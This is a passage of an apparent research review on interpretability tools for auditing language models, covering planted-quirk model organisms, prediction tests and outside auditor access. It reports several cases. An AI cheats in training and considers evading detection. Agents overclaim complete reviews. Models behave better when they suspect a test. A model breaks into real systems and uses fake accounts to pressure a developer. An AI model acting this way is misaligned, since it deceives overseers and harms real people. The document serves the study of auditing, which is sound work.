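Yoo also ran a separate causal test on Gemma, whose results the auditor never received. It used short multiple-choice questions about how binding a rule was or who had authority under it. Each question had a clean prompt and an altered one. Yoo copied an activation from the clean prompt into the altered one, at one layer and one position, and measured how far Gemma's preference for the correct answer recovered:

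*R* = (*m*ₚₐₜ𝒸ₕₑ𝒹 − *m*ₐₗₜₑᵣₑ𝒹) / (*m*𝒸ₗₑₐₙ − *m*ₐₗₜₑᵣₑ𝒹)

Here *m* is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. A value of 0 means the copied activation had no effect, and 1 means full recovery.

For questions about how binding a rule was, *R* reached 0.20 at layer 7 and 0.14 at layer 8, both at the last token of the prompt. Both values exceeded the threshold of 0.09, which Yoo set using random layers and positions. For questions about authority, *R* did not exceed the threshold at any location. When the prompt was worded differently, the effect also disappeared for questions about how binding a rule was. The main result is also based on only six pairs of prompts for each kind of question.

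Yoo concludes that the test found a narrow signal connected with choosing an answer, rather than a stable mechanism for understanding obligations. The auditor cited labels for much broader ideas. The test did not examine those labels individually, so it cannot show which were misleading.

### Stronger models and human readers

Models stronger than a 7-billion-parameter auditor make similar mistakes. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on output from the search tools of a historical archive. One tool reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched, because it could return only 20. Jeffries compared such output with a clearer version that disclosed the limits and sometimes included instructions for the agent on how to handle them.

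For errors about search coverage, totals and estimates, the clearer version cut the share of answers with unsupported claims from 62–100% to 0–20%. It barely helped with a fourth kind of error, presenting a document's number as the number of a scanned page, which agents still did in 94% of answers. This resembles the error in Yoo's shuffled reports, where the evidence was genuine but belonged to something else. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes the same problem in papers by nine AI research agents. Most of their unsupported numbers were real results attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run, and checking only that each number existed somewhere in the agent's files would accept almost all of them.

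Jeffries also tested what a model needs to catch such errors. When asked whether the tool's output supported 46 false answers, models acting as verifiers accepted them 96% of the time. Adding the missing facts reduced this to 61%. When the models had the missing facts and were asked instead whether the answers were correct, they accepted none.

Much less is known about how people read interpretability output. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that almost all the evidence comes from other kinds of explanation, such as heat maps. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Their figures imply that people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when they saw an argument for the answer, and 47% when they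 saw arguments on both sides. Each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so the differences could be due to chance.

Readers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether they have judged a model correctly. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding written explanations to charts raised people's ratings of how well they understood a model and how much they trusted it, but these ratings don't measure the accuracy of their judgments.

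People who know the tools want to examine the evidence behind a label. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) watched five PhD students explore SAE features. The students commonly asked for the whole text instead of a short extract. Without it, they sometimes could not tell what a feature meant, or whether the model or the answer in the data was wrong. Pasting an extract back into the tool did not always reproduce the original activation, because words outside the extract had contributed to it.

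### What an interface for reviewers could include

Nobody appears to have tested an interface that combines these lessons. The table uses invented figures to show how an entry for the repair assistant's "sales copy" feature might look.

| Part of the entry | What the reviewer would see | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 2 of 40 replies about newer machines and 29 of 40 about older ones recommend a replacement, with full replies attached | Yoo's hybrid package is similar, but its size confuses the result |
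| Irrelevant-evidence control | Given features from a travel assistant, the auditor cites none of them | Yoo used one to compare packages, but not to help reviewers |
| Clean comparison | The feature is active in 9 of 50 replies, against 1 of 50 from an ordinary assistant built on the same model | Researchers have tested comparisons on planted objectives, without reviewers |
| Causal check | Suppressing the feature reduces the 29 recommendations to 12, while suppressing a random feature leaves 28 | Researchers have tested features this way, but not as a condition for citing them in reports |
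| Case against | The feature is also active on ordinary advertisements | Palod and colleagues tested two-sided arguments about answers to science problems, not audit reports |

An irrelevant-evidence control is more demanding when the wrong evidence resembles the right evidence. Lek and colleagues compared NLA descriptions of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the lending of a book fits both texts, so it cannot show who lent it. They also found that 76–93% of the claims in descriptions from four published NLAs were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. An auditor who pasted such descriptions into a report would pass on many unsupported or false details.

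Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the autoencoders' descriptions by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded claims a language model could verify. When they rewarded such claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. An audit report full of cautious statements might likewise contain fewer errors but be of little use to a reviewer.

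In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) learned a shared set of features from four public models and used it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on what the shared features could not reconstruct. They planted three objectives, including promotion of a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six cases. They tested an ordinary SAE on only one model, where it did not match this result.

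A model can differ from others for harmless reasons, and the comparison models may have their own flaws. Wu and Che therefore treat an active feature as evidence about the target only if it has further support, such as a match with the difference in behaviour or a response to intervention.

A causal check needs its own comparison, because suppressing a feature may damage the model in general. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses the ratio

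specificity = effect on what the label describes / effect on everything else

A ratio near 1 gives no reason to believe the label, and even a high ratio does not show that the feature usually causes the behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) constructs an example in which a feature has the right label and changes the output as expected, but the model normally produces its answer another way. In such a case, the auditor could still say that changing the feature changes the behaviour.

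An audit report could state how strong the evidence is for each feature label. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics study, calls a feature a "candidate" when it is associated with a concept, "validated" when it passes further tests against controls, and "causal" only when interventions also have a sufficiently large and specific effect. It fixes the thresholds in advance, so nobody can lower them for a feature that fits a preferred explanation.

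If the evidence comes from an activation oracle, the reviewer should not rely on the oracle's stated confidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, found no useful signal in stated confidence when oracles were used to name secret words. In one example, stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer. Agreement between repeated answers, which Bauer and colleagues used as a filter, was more informative. Over 20 attempts, the right answer came up 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%. Instead of stated confidence, a report could give the share of repeated attempts that produced the reported answer.

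Reviewers also need a record of what the auditor examined. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. For every model tested, most reports from incomplete runs either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. An automatic log of the prompts, layers and features the auditor examined would let reviewers find such gaps without relying on the auditor's account.

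## Whether success on planted flaws carries over to natural ones

Researchers have tested interpretability tools almost entirely on flaws they planted themselves. A flaw that arises by accident during ordinary training may be represented differently inside the model, so a tool that does well in an auditing game could fail in a real audit. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how the tools' performance depends on the way a flaw was planted. A fourth tested the tools on behaviour that nobody planted and found that they did not help.

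### The traces that narrow training leaves

Researchers usually make a model organism by training a finished chat model further on thousands of texts about a single subject, which they call narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that this changes the model's activations even on text unrelated to the subject.

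They ran each model, before and after the extra training, on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens they calculated

δ = average of (middle-layer activation after the extra training − activation before it)

They then turned δ into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a related method that inserts an activation into a prompt designed to make the model name it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful". They also steered the models with δ. When they asked a model trained to love cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced "a cozy cat coffee".

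The study covered 33 model organisms, including models that hide a secret word. A GPT-5 agent that received the words and the steered text, and could send five prompts to the models, identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without these traces did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The standard for success was fairly low. For the baking model, the agent only had to say that the training was about baking, so an auditor would still have to discover that the baking advice was wrong. The agent with the traces earned at least 4 points out of 5, which required more specific details, for 30% of the organisms.

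Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can make better predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along δ with the original model's value. The three models they tried became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting unrelated text.

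A real flaw would probably not leave such an obvious trace, because developers train their models on a wide variety of text. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces, and the traces from narrow training weakened when the researchers mixed in unrelated text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten about the subject made a considerable difference, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 points out of 5. But mixing also made some models, especially the smallest Llama model, less likely to accept the false facts, so the traces may have faded partly because the quirk itself was weaker.

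### The same quirk, planted in seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing models that show the same quirk about equally often. They chose three harmless quirks: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. The models were small, with about a billion parameters each.

Six of the seven training methods start from a finished model. The researchers trained it on chat transcripts, on invented documents, or on pairs of better and worse answers using DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic, since a real flaw could enter a model through a slight bias in a large dataset. OLMo 2, one of the two base models, has public training data, so the researchers could repeat its original DPO stage with the quirk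 worked into less than 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs. For the other base model, Gemma 3, they added a DPO stage of the same kind.

This produced 61 models, including some that the researchers retrained with the data in a different order or from a different source. They made 96 more by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" that already has the quirk. Each student had a different base model from its teacher.

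To match the models, the researchers measured

quirk expression rate = responses that show the quirk ÷ responses to prompts that might trigger it

They adjusted the amount of training and the size of each training step until the rates were similar. Otherwise, a comparison could be misleading. Suppose training on transcripts produced a model that recommended Italian food in 60% of its answers about meals, and DPO produced one that did so in 10%. If a tool found the quirk only in the first model, the reason might be the strength of the quirk rather than the training method.

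| Quirk (OLMo models) | Rate in the original model | Rates after training by the different methods |
|---|---|---|
| False cake advice | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

The match is not perfect, since 14.5% is more than 1.5 times 9.2%. The researchers also checked that the quirks rarely appeared in unrelated conversations and that a language model could not easily spot them in ordinary answers. They left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results because those models failed the second check.

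### How well each tool read the quirks

The researchers applied the tools to differences in activations between each model and its original version, using prompts unrelated to the quirk. For activation oracles, a language model that did not know the quirk tried to name it from the oracle's answers. The figures below are averages over the three quirks and both base models.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Success with an activation oracle |
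|---|---|
| All seven training methods together | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO alone | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a transcript-trained teacher | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a document-trained teacher | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher given DPO after it was finished | 6.0% |
| Distillation from an integrated-DPO teacher | 4.8% |

An auditor with an activation oracle would therefore have done about four times as well on the whole set of trained models as on those made by the most realistic method. Distillation from a DPO teacher took much less computing power and produced models that were at least as hard to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms may be easier to read partly because their training texts have an unnatural style. A distilled student learns only from its teacher's normal-sounding answers.

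Prasanna and colleagues found that distilled copies of AuditBench models confessed more readily than the originals when questioned, but they did not read the copies' activations. So a copy may be easier to audit by questioning than the original, even if its activations are harder to read.

In the steering test, one language model compared steered text with ordinary text and proposed a quirk, and another scored the proposal from 1 to 5 for relevance. The models trained with integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest scores for nearly every combination of quirk and base model, as they did with activation oracles. The distilled models tested were also generally harder to read by steering.

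The logit lens results varied more. The next table gives the average probability the lens assigned to quirk-related words, at whichever of three layers gave the highest value. All these models are based on OLMo.

| Training method | False cake advice | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Later DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
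| Later DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.88% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | Left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | Left out |

The submarine quirk was by far the easiest to read with unmixed transcripts, but that method left almost no sign of the cake and Italian food quirks. The cake quirk was easiest to read with documents, and the Italian food quirk with integrated DPO, which was the hardest method for submarines. Many of the low figures are no higher than the researchers would expect from noise. This test was also easier than an audit because the judge who picked out the relevant words already knew the quirk.

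The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how a model represents information from one layer to the next. Its results followed a similar pattern, partly because the two lenses are identical at the last layer. Distillation generally lowered the scores for both.

These differences were not just luck in training, because the results barely changed when the researchers retrained the cake models on the same data in a different order. The submarine models generally became harder to read when they were trained on newly written examples of the same quirk. A benchmark that uses one training method, or even one set of examples, could therefore favour a tool that would do badly on another version of the same flaw. AuditBench's results also differed by training method, but its designers did not match the models for how often they showed the behaviour.

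Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirks harder to read once the rates were matched. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it substantially lowered success in two, substantially raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

SAEs contributed so little that the researchers left them out of the main comparison. Only one of 12 models had more quirk-related features than expected from noise when the prompts were unrelated, but all five submarine models did when the prompts were about military subjects. An auditor who already suspected something about military conversations could have used the SAE to find the submarines, but it would probably not have led the auditor to that subject.

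The best results also generally required the original model for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural counterpart to compare with. They acknowledge that their models are small, that the quirks are harmless, and that integrated DPO changes only one stage of training. They expect a quirk learned at an earlier stage to be even harder to detect, but they did not test this.

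### What makes a model organism realistic

Training can also make a model organism unrealistic by damaging it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two of the cake models from this collection. Both show the quirk at the same rate, but in ordinary conversation one answers normally and the other repeats itself. Nobody would release the second model, so a tool's success or failure on it is weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a real audit.

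They propose checking that a model organism shows the planted behaviour when it is supposed to, that it keeps the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and that its written reasoning and activations do not make it obvious that somebody has altered it.

When the researchers applied these checks to 19 of the cake, food and submarine models, the logit lens worked better on those that were more like the original. Its success correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). This complicates the idea that realistic models are harder to read. Integrated DPO resembles real training and often hides a quirk, but quirks seem easier to see in models that keep more of their abilities, at least with the logit lens.

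Wang and colleagues then planted three biases in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered medical questions. The biased models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. Of the models they trained, the researchers kept the 163 that showed their bias often enough and only for the intended patients. An AI agent that had not trained the models saw ten examples of biased answers and had to work out the bias. It could question the model and, in some runs, also use honesty steering, the Jacobian lens or an SAE.

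All three tools helped with the race bias, but steering lowered the agent's average score on the age bias by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. The link between a model's quality and how easily a tool could reveal its bias also varied. The Jacobian lens showed more words relevant to the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), but fewer words relevant to the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40).

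The researchers stress that these links are correlations. They did not change a model's abilities while holding everything else constant, so the training method could have affected both the abilities and the tool's success. For example, DPO might preserve a model's medical knowledge and separately store the bias in a form that the lens can read. In that case, making a model more knowledgeable would not make its bias easier to find.

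Wang and colleagues also disagree with Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific reason, because in all six of their comparisons it made the model's written reasoning less like the original's. The models picked up the formatting of the chat data, and the share of reasoning texts with bulleted lists rose from 1.5% in the original model to 11.1%. Their medical models had almost no readable traces to begin with, so mixing had nothing to correct.

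They prefer to train with DPO and then move the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

final weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

On one model with the age bias, lowering *q* raised medical accuracy from 82% of the original model's to as much as 97%. The bias was as strong as before at *q* = 0.8, but at 0.6 it was too weak to count. The method makes a model organism more like an ordinary model, but it still starts with a flaw that somebody chose and planted.

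### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

In the prompt-change test mentioned earlier, Karvonen and colleagues studied strange behaviour that already existed in ordinary models, rather than planting it. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in various ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit to work out its causes.

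In one conversation, a user asked the open model Gemma 3 27B to explain some code that included a function called randomNum. The function takes two numbers, named max and min, and returns

floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is a fraction between 0 and 1 and "floor" rounds down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma said that it lay between 2 and 9. It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two numbers *a* and *b* and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The names had evidently misled Gemma, since "max" suggests an upper limit.

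The researchers turned such experiments into claims for another AI agent, the predictor, to judge. Each claim was that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled the claims as follows.

| Measured change in the rate | Label |
|---|---|
| 50 points or more | True |
| Between 15 and 50 points | Left out |
| 15 points or less | False |

Renaming the numbers changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim was true. The gap between the thresholds guards against wrong labels. With 30 responses to each prompt, chance alone will make two measurements of a behaviour that occurs half the time differ by 13 points or more about a third of the time. The false claims were not easy to dismiss, because each came from an explanation the investigator had considered worth testing.

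The predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, had built neither the target models nor the tools, and the target models came from other companies, so it was an outsider in all three senses. One of the two other predictors, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came from Google, which also developed Gemma. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles and three had helped develop NLAs, so they were not outsiders to the tools and had no obvious reason to want them to fail.

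The table gives each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The set was evenly split between true and false claims before the final quality checks. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

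No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and SAE considerably lowered Gemini's. The results were similar for a second, smaller target model. The researchers also varied the number of tool calls Opus had and the number of tokens per call. The change in its score stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

### When the output shows a connection but not a cause

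Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what causes the behaviour, and the tools' output hardly ever included this. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. The NLA descriptions that the predictor had requested gave the cause for only three of them (0.6%). When the researchers checked the descriptions of every token, the figure rose only to 1.2%, so choosing better tokens would not have helped much. NLA training may partly explain this, since a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without including the cause of the behaviour.

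A judge found at least one vaguer hint of the right connection for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Most of these hints repeated what the predictor could already see in the conversation. Adding the hints to its prediction raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

The predictor therefore had to guess at causes from ideas that appeared together, which could mislead it. In one case, Gemma had to call a tool for looking up the goals of a streamer on the video site Twitch. The user had not named a streamer, but Gemma filled in "xqc", a real and famous one. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool, the only place it appeared in the prompt, and the behaviour disappeared when the researchers changed that default. But NLA descriptions at this point often mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen one for being famous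 and that changing the default would make no difference. It put the probability that the change would remove the behaviour at 56% without the NLA and 32% with it.

The same tool helped in another case. Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it, and the predictor had to judge whether Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the code without its surroundings. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but not the surroundings, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the explanation. The predictor raised its probability that Gemma would repeat the mistake from 25% to 72%, and Gemma did repeat it.

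Over 80% of the answers that changed after Opus used the NLA moved towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% when it did not, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out overall. Opus may have inferred from the lack of a stated cause that there was none.

An auditor could make the same mistake with the repair assistant. Suppose the "sales copy" feature is more active when a customer mentions an old machine. The machine's age might cause the sales talk, or owners of old machines might ask about more serious faults, which cause it instead. The SAE's output would look the same in both cases. The auditor could tell the two causes apart only because the paired questions kept the fault the same and changed the age.

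### What the failure does and does not count against

The predictor could read the target model's activations but could not change them or edit the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues imposed this restriction because editing the prompt would have revealed the answer, and changing the activations could have nearly revealed it. The result is therefore not evidence against steering or against suppressing a feature to see its effect. It is also not evidence against methods that trace how features influence one another, which might reveal causes that descriptions of separate activations miss.

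An auditor with access to a model would not need any of these tools for this task, because running the edit would be simpler. A complete investigation with CHIVE costs about two dollars, excluding the target model's running costs. The researchers accept that the tools are unnecessary here and regard the test as a stand-in for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. An auditor who uses an NLA to answer such a question has no easy way to check the answer. If the NLA adds nothing on questions with known answers, the auditor has reason to trust it less on this one.

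Predicting the effect of an edit also differs from discovering a flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses, but here the predictor was given the hypothesis and only had to judge it. Karvonen and colleagues question how much NLAs help even with finding hypotheses. They took four cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model behaved oddly, including the one where Claude reported 491 although its calculator had returned 492. They described the behaviour, but not the explanation, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the right explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

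That fairly challenges the idea that auditors need an NLA to think of such explanations. But somebody had already noticed and described the behaviour, which can be the hardest part of an audit. In the hidden-objective game, agents without an NLA or the training data won less than 3% of the time, so guessing was not enough there. Karvonen and colleagues agree that tools may still help auditors find planted quirks or search many transcripts for something odd.

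They also suggest why tools do better in auditing games. A planted quirk often makes the activations represent ideas that have no source in the prompt. If a model represents the word "gold" at the start of every answer, whatever the user asked, an auditor has an obvious lead. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt, so Gemma's activations would represent it even if it had no effect on the answer.

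But the test differs from an auditing game in two ways. Nobody planted the behaviour, and the agent had to predict it instead of discovering it, so the test cannot show which difference made the tools fail. Giving agents the same prediction task on models with planted quirks would help separate the two effects. The test also covers only behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of responses and had a fairly clear cause that editing the prompt could reveal. A hidden objective might appear far less often, and its cause might lie in the model's training instead of in anything the user wrote.

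The result counts against assuming that a tool that helps auditors with planted flaws will also help them with a different task on an ordinary model. It also gives auditors little reason to accept a causal explanation based only on activation oracles, NLA descriptions or SAE labels. If an auditor can edit the prompt and measure what changes, as with randomNum, that experiment is better evidence than the tool's output.

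## What outside auditors have been able to do with deployed models

Auditors already use interpretability tools on commercial models, but almost all the published cases come from developers' own staff. When a developer keeps a model's weights private, outside auditors have mostly worked with the model's answers, its written reasoning, and documents the developer agreed to share. Anyone can run the tools on a model with public weights, such as Gemma 3, as Karvonen and colleagues did in the prompt-change test.

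### Anthropic's audits of its own models

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English question in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five of these conversations, each with a different language. The foreign language appeared in the NLA descriptions well before the model wrote anything in it. The descriptions also suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English.

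In the Russian conversation, the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne", so the mention of vodka wasn't needed to cause the switch. The descriptions eventually led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired an English translation of a question with an answer still in the original language.

Nobody had planted this flaw, so the case is some evidence that NLAs can help with natural flaws. But anyone who saw a reply in Russian would have noticed the problem, and the NLA only helped explain it. The strongest confirmation came from the training data, which an outside auditor might never see. The Anthropic researchers had also built the tool and worked for the developer, so they were outsiders in the first sense at most.

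Anthropic also used NLAs on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had cheated on a task during training. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed the model thinking about how to avoid detection. This finding is harder to confirm than the language switching, which the researchers traced to faulty training data.

Much of what Anthropic has published from these audits concerns whether Claude recognised that it was being tested. In one test, Claude had the chance to do damage while writing code, for example by deleting important files. The NLA descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, it was under 1%, so the descriptions do not show these signs indiscriminately. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues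 rewrote the tests to be more realistic, the signs became less common.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes two more of Anthropic's experiments in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). In the first, Anthropic used probes and a tool that describes activations in words, and found unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model expressed. In the second, it suppressed directions in the activations related to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The second result is more useful to an auditor because it connects test awareness to behaviour, although suppressing a direction can also disturb a model in other ways.

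By November 2026, Anthropic routinely included such readings in its audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked the awareness to a choice the model made. LessWrong contributor cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

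According to the same post, Anthropic says little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a fair criticism, because a model that behaves better because it suspects a test and one that behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real would both score high on awareness, but should affect a reader's confidence in the audit differently.

### What each level of access allows

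Anthropic's researchers could combine activations, weights and training data, but an outside auditor may have only some of these. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguished black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and added "outside-the-box" access to information about how a developer made and deployed a model. The table divides these categories further to match the tools in the earlier studies.

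| Access | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Chat | Ask questions, run standard tests, and use automated testers such as Petri. Prefilling also requires control over the start of the reply. |
| Raw written reasoning | Look for plans or mentions of a test. If the auditor can also edit the reasoning, see how the behaviour changes. |
| Activations | Use probes, the logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles and NLAs. Steering also requires permission to change the activations. |
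| Permission to train | Check whether a few examples bring out a hidden ability, as they did with Cedar. |
| Weights | Do all of the above, build new tools for the model, and compare it with an earlier version if one is available. |
| Training data and internal documents | Search for the source of a behaviour, and design tests around what the developer did. |

A developer can grant each kind of access separately. For instance, three of the four teams in the hidden-objective game had training data, while the blue team in the sandbagging game had full weights but at first no permission to train.

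Access to activations alone may also be less useful than it sounds. For instance, an auditor without the weights cannot train an NLA and must rely on one built by the company under audit, with little means of checking how well it works.

### What outside bodies have received

No outside body appears to have published an audit of a closed model that relied on reading its activations. Apollo Research says it has worked with all the leading developers on tests before release, but in May 2026 it was still calling for outside evaluators to have access to activations.

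METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had very different levels of access across its reviews. In 2025, when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

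That October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and that of its evaluators. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

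Outside scrutiny can uncover problems even before the outsiders start work. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Having to hand over records led Anthropic to find the missed transcripts, and no interpretability tool was involved.

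The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has investigated a deployed model's misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

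In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation for AISI and studied the model's behaviour and reasoning. Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

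Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. But they reached different conclusions about why newer models behaved better. Either better training or a greater awareness of being tested could explain the improvement. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the test but different behaviour outside it, so repeating the test cannot show which is correct.

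### When a model suspects a test

A model that behaves better under test can pass an audit and still do harm in use. The size of the error depends on how often it suspects a test and how much the suspicion matters:

rate of bad behaviour in the audit = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Here *s* is the share of audit conversations in which the model suspects a test, *a* is how often it misbehaves when it does, and *b* is how often it misbehaves when it does not. Suppose the repair assistant pushes a new machine on 60% of people with old machines, but on only 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of the auditor's conversations, the auditor will measure

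0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%

Real customers rarely arouse the assistant's suspicion, so they would get the sales talk almost 60% of the time. An auditor who could accurately read suspicion from the activations could pick out the tenth of the conversations in which the assistant suspected nothing, and would find the sales talk in almost 60% of them. Steering could reveal the same rate by removing the suspicion. Both methods depend on the tool correctly identifying what the assistant suspects.

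Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 to measure how its suspicions of being tested affected its behaviour. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required the ability to change the model's reasoning, which ordinary chat access does not provide, but it did not require access to activations.

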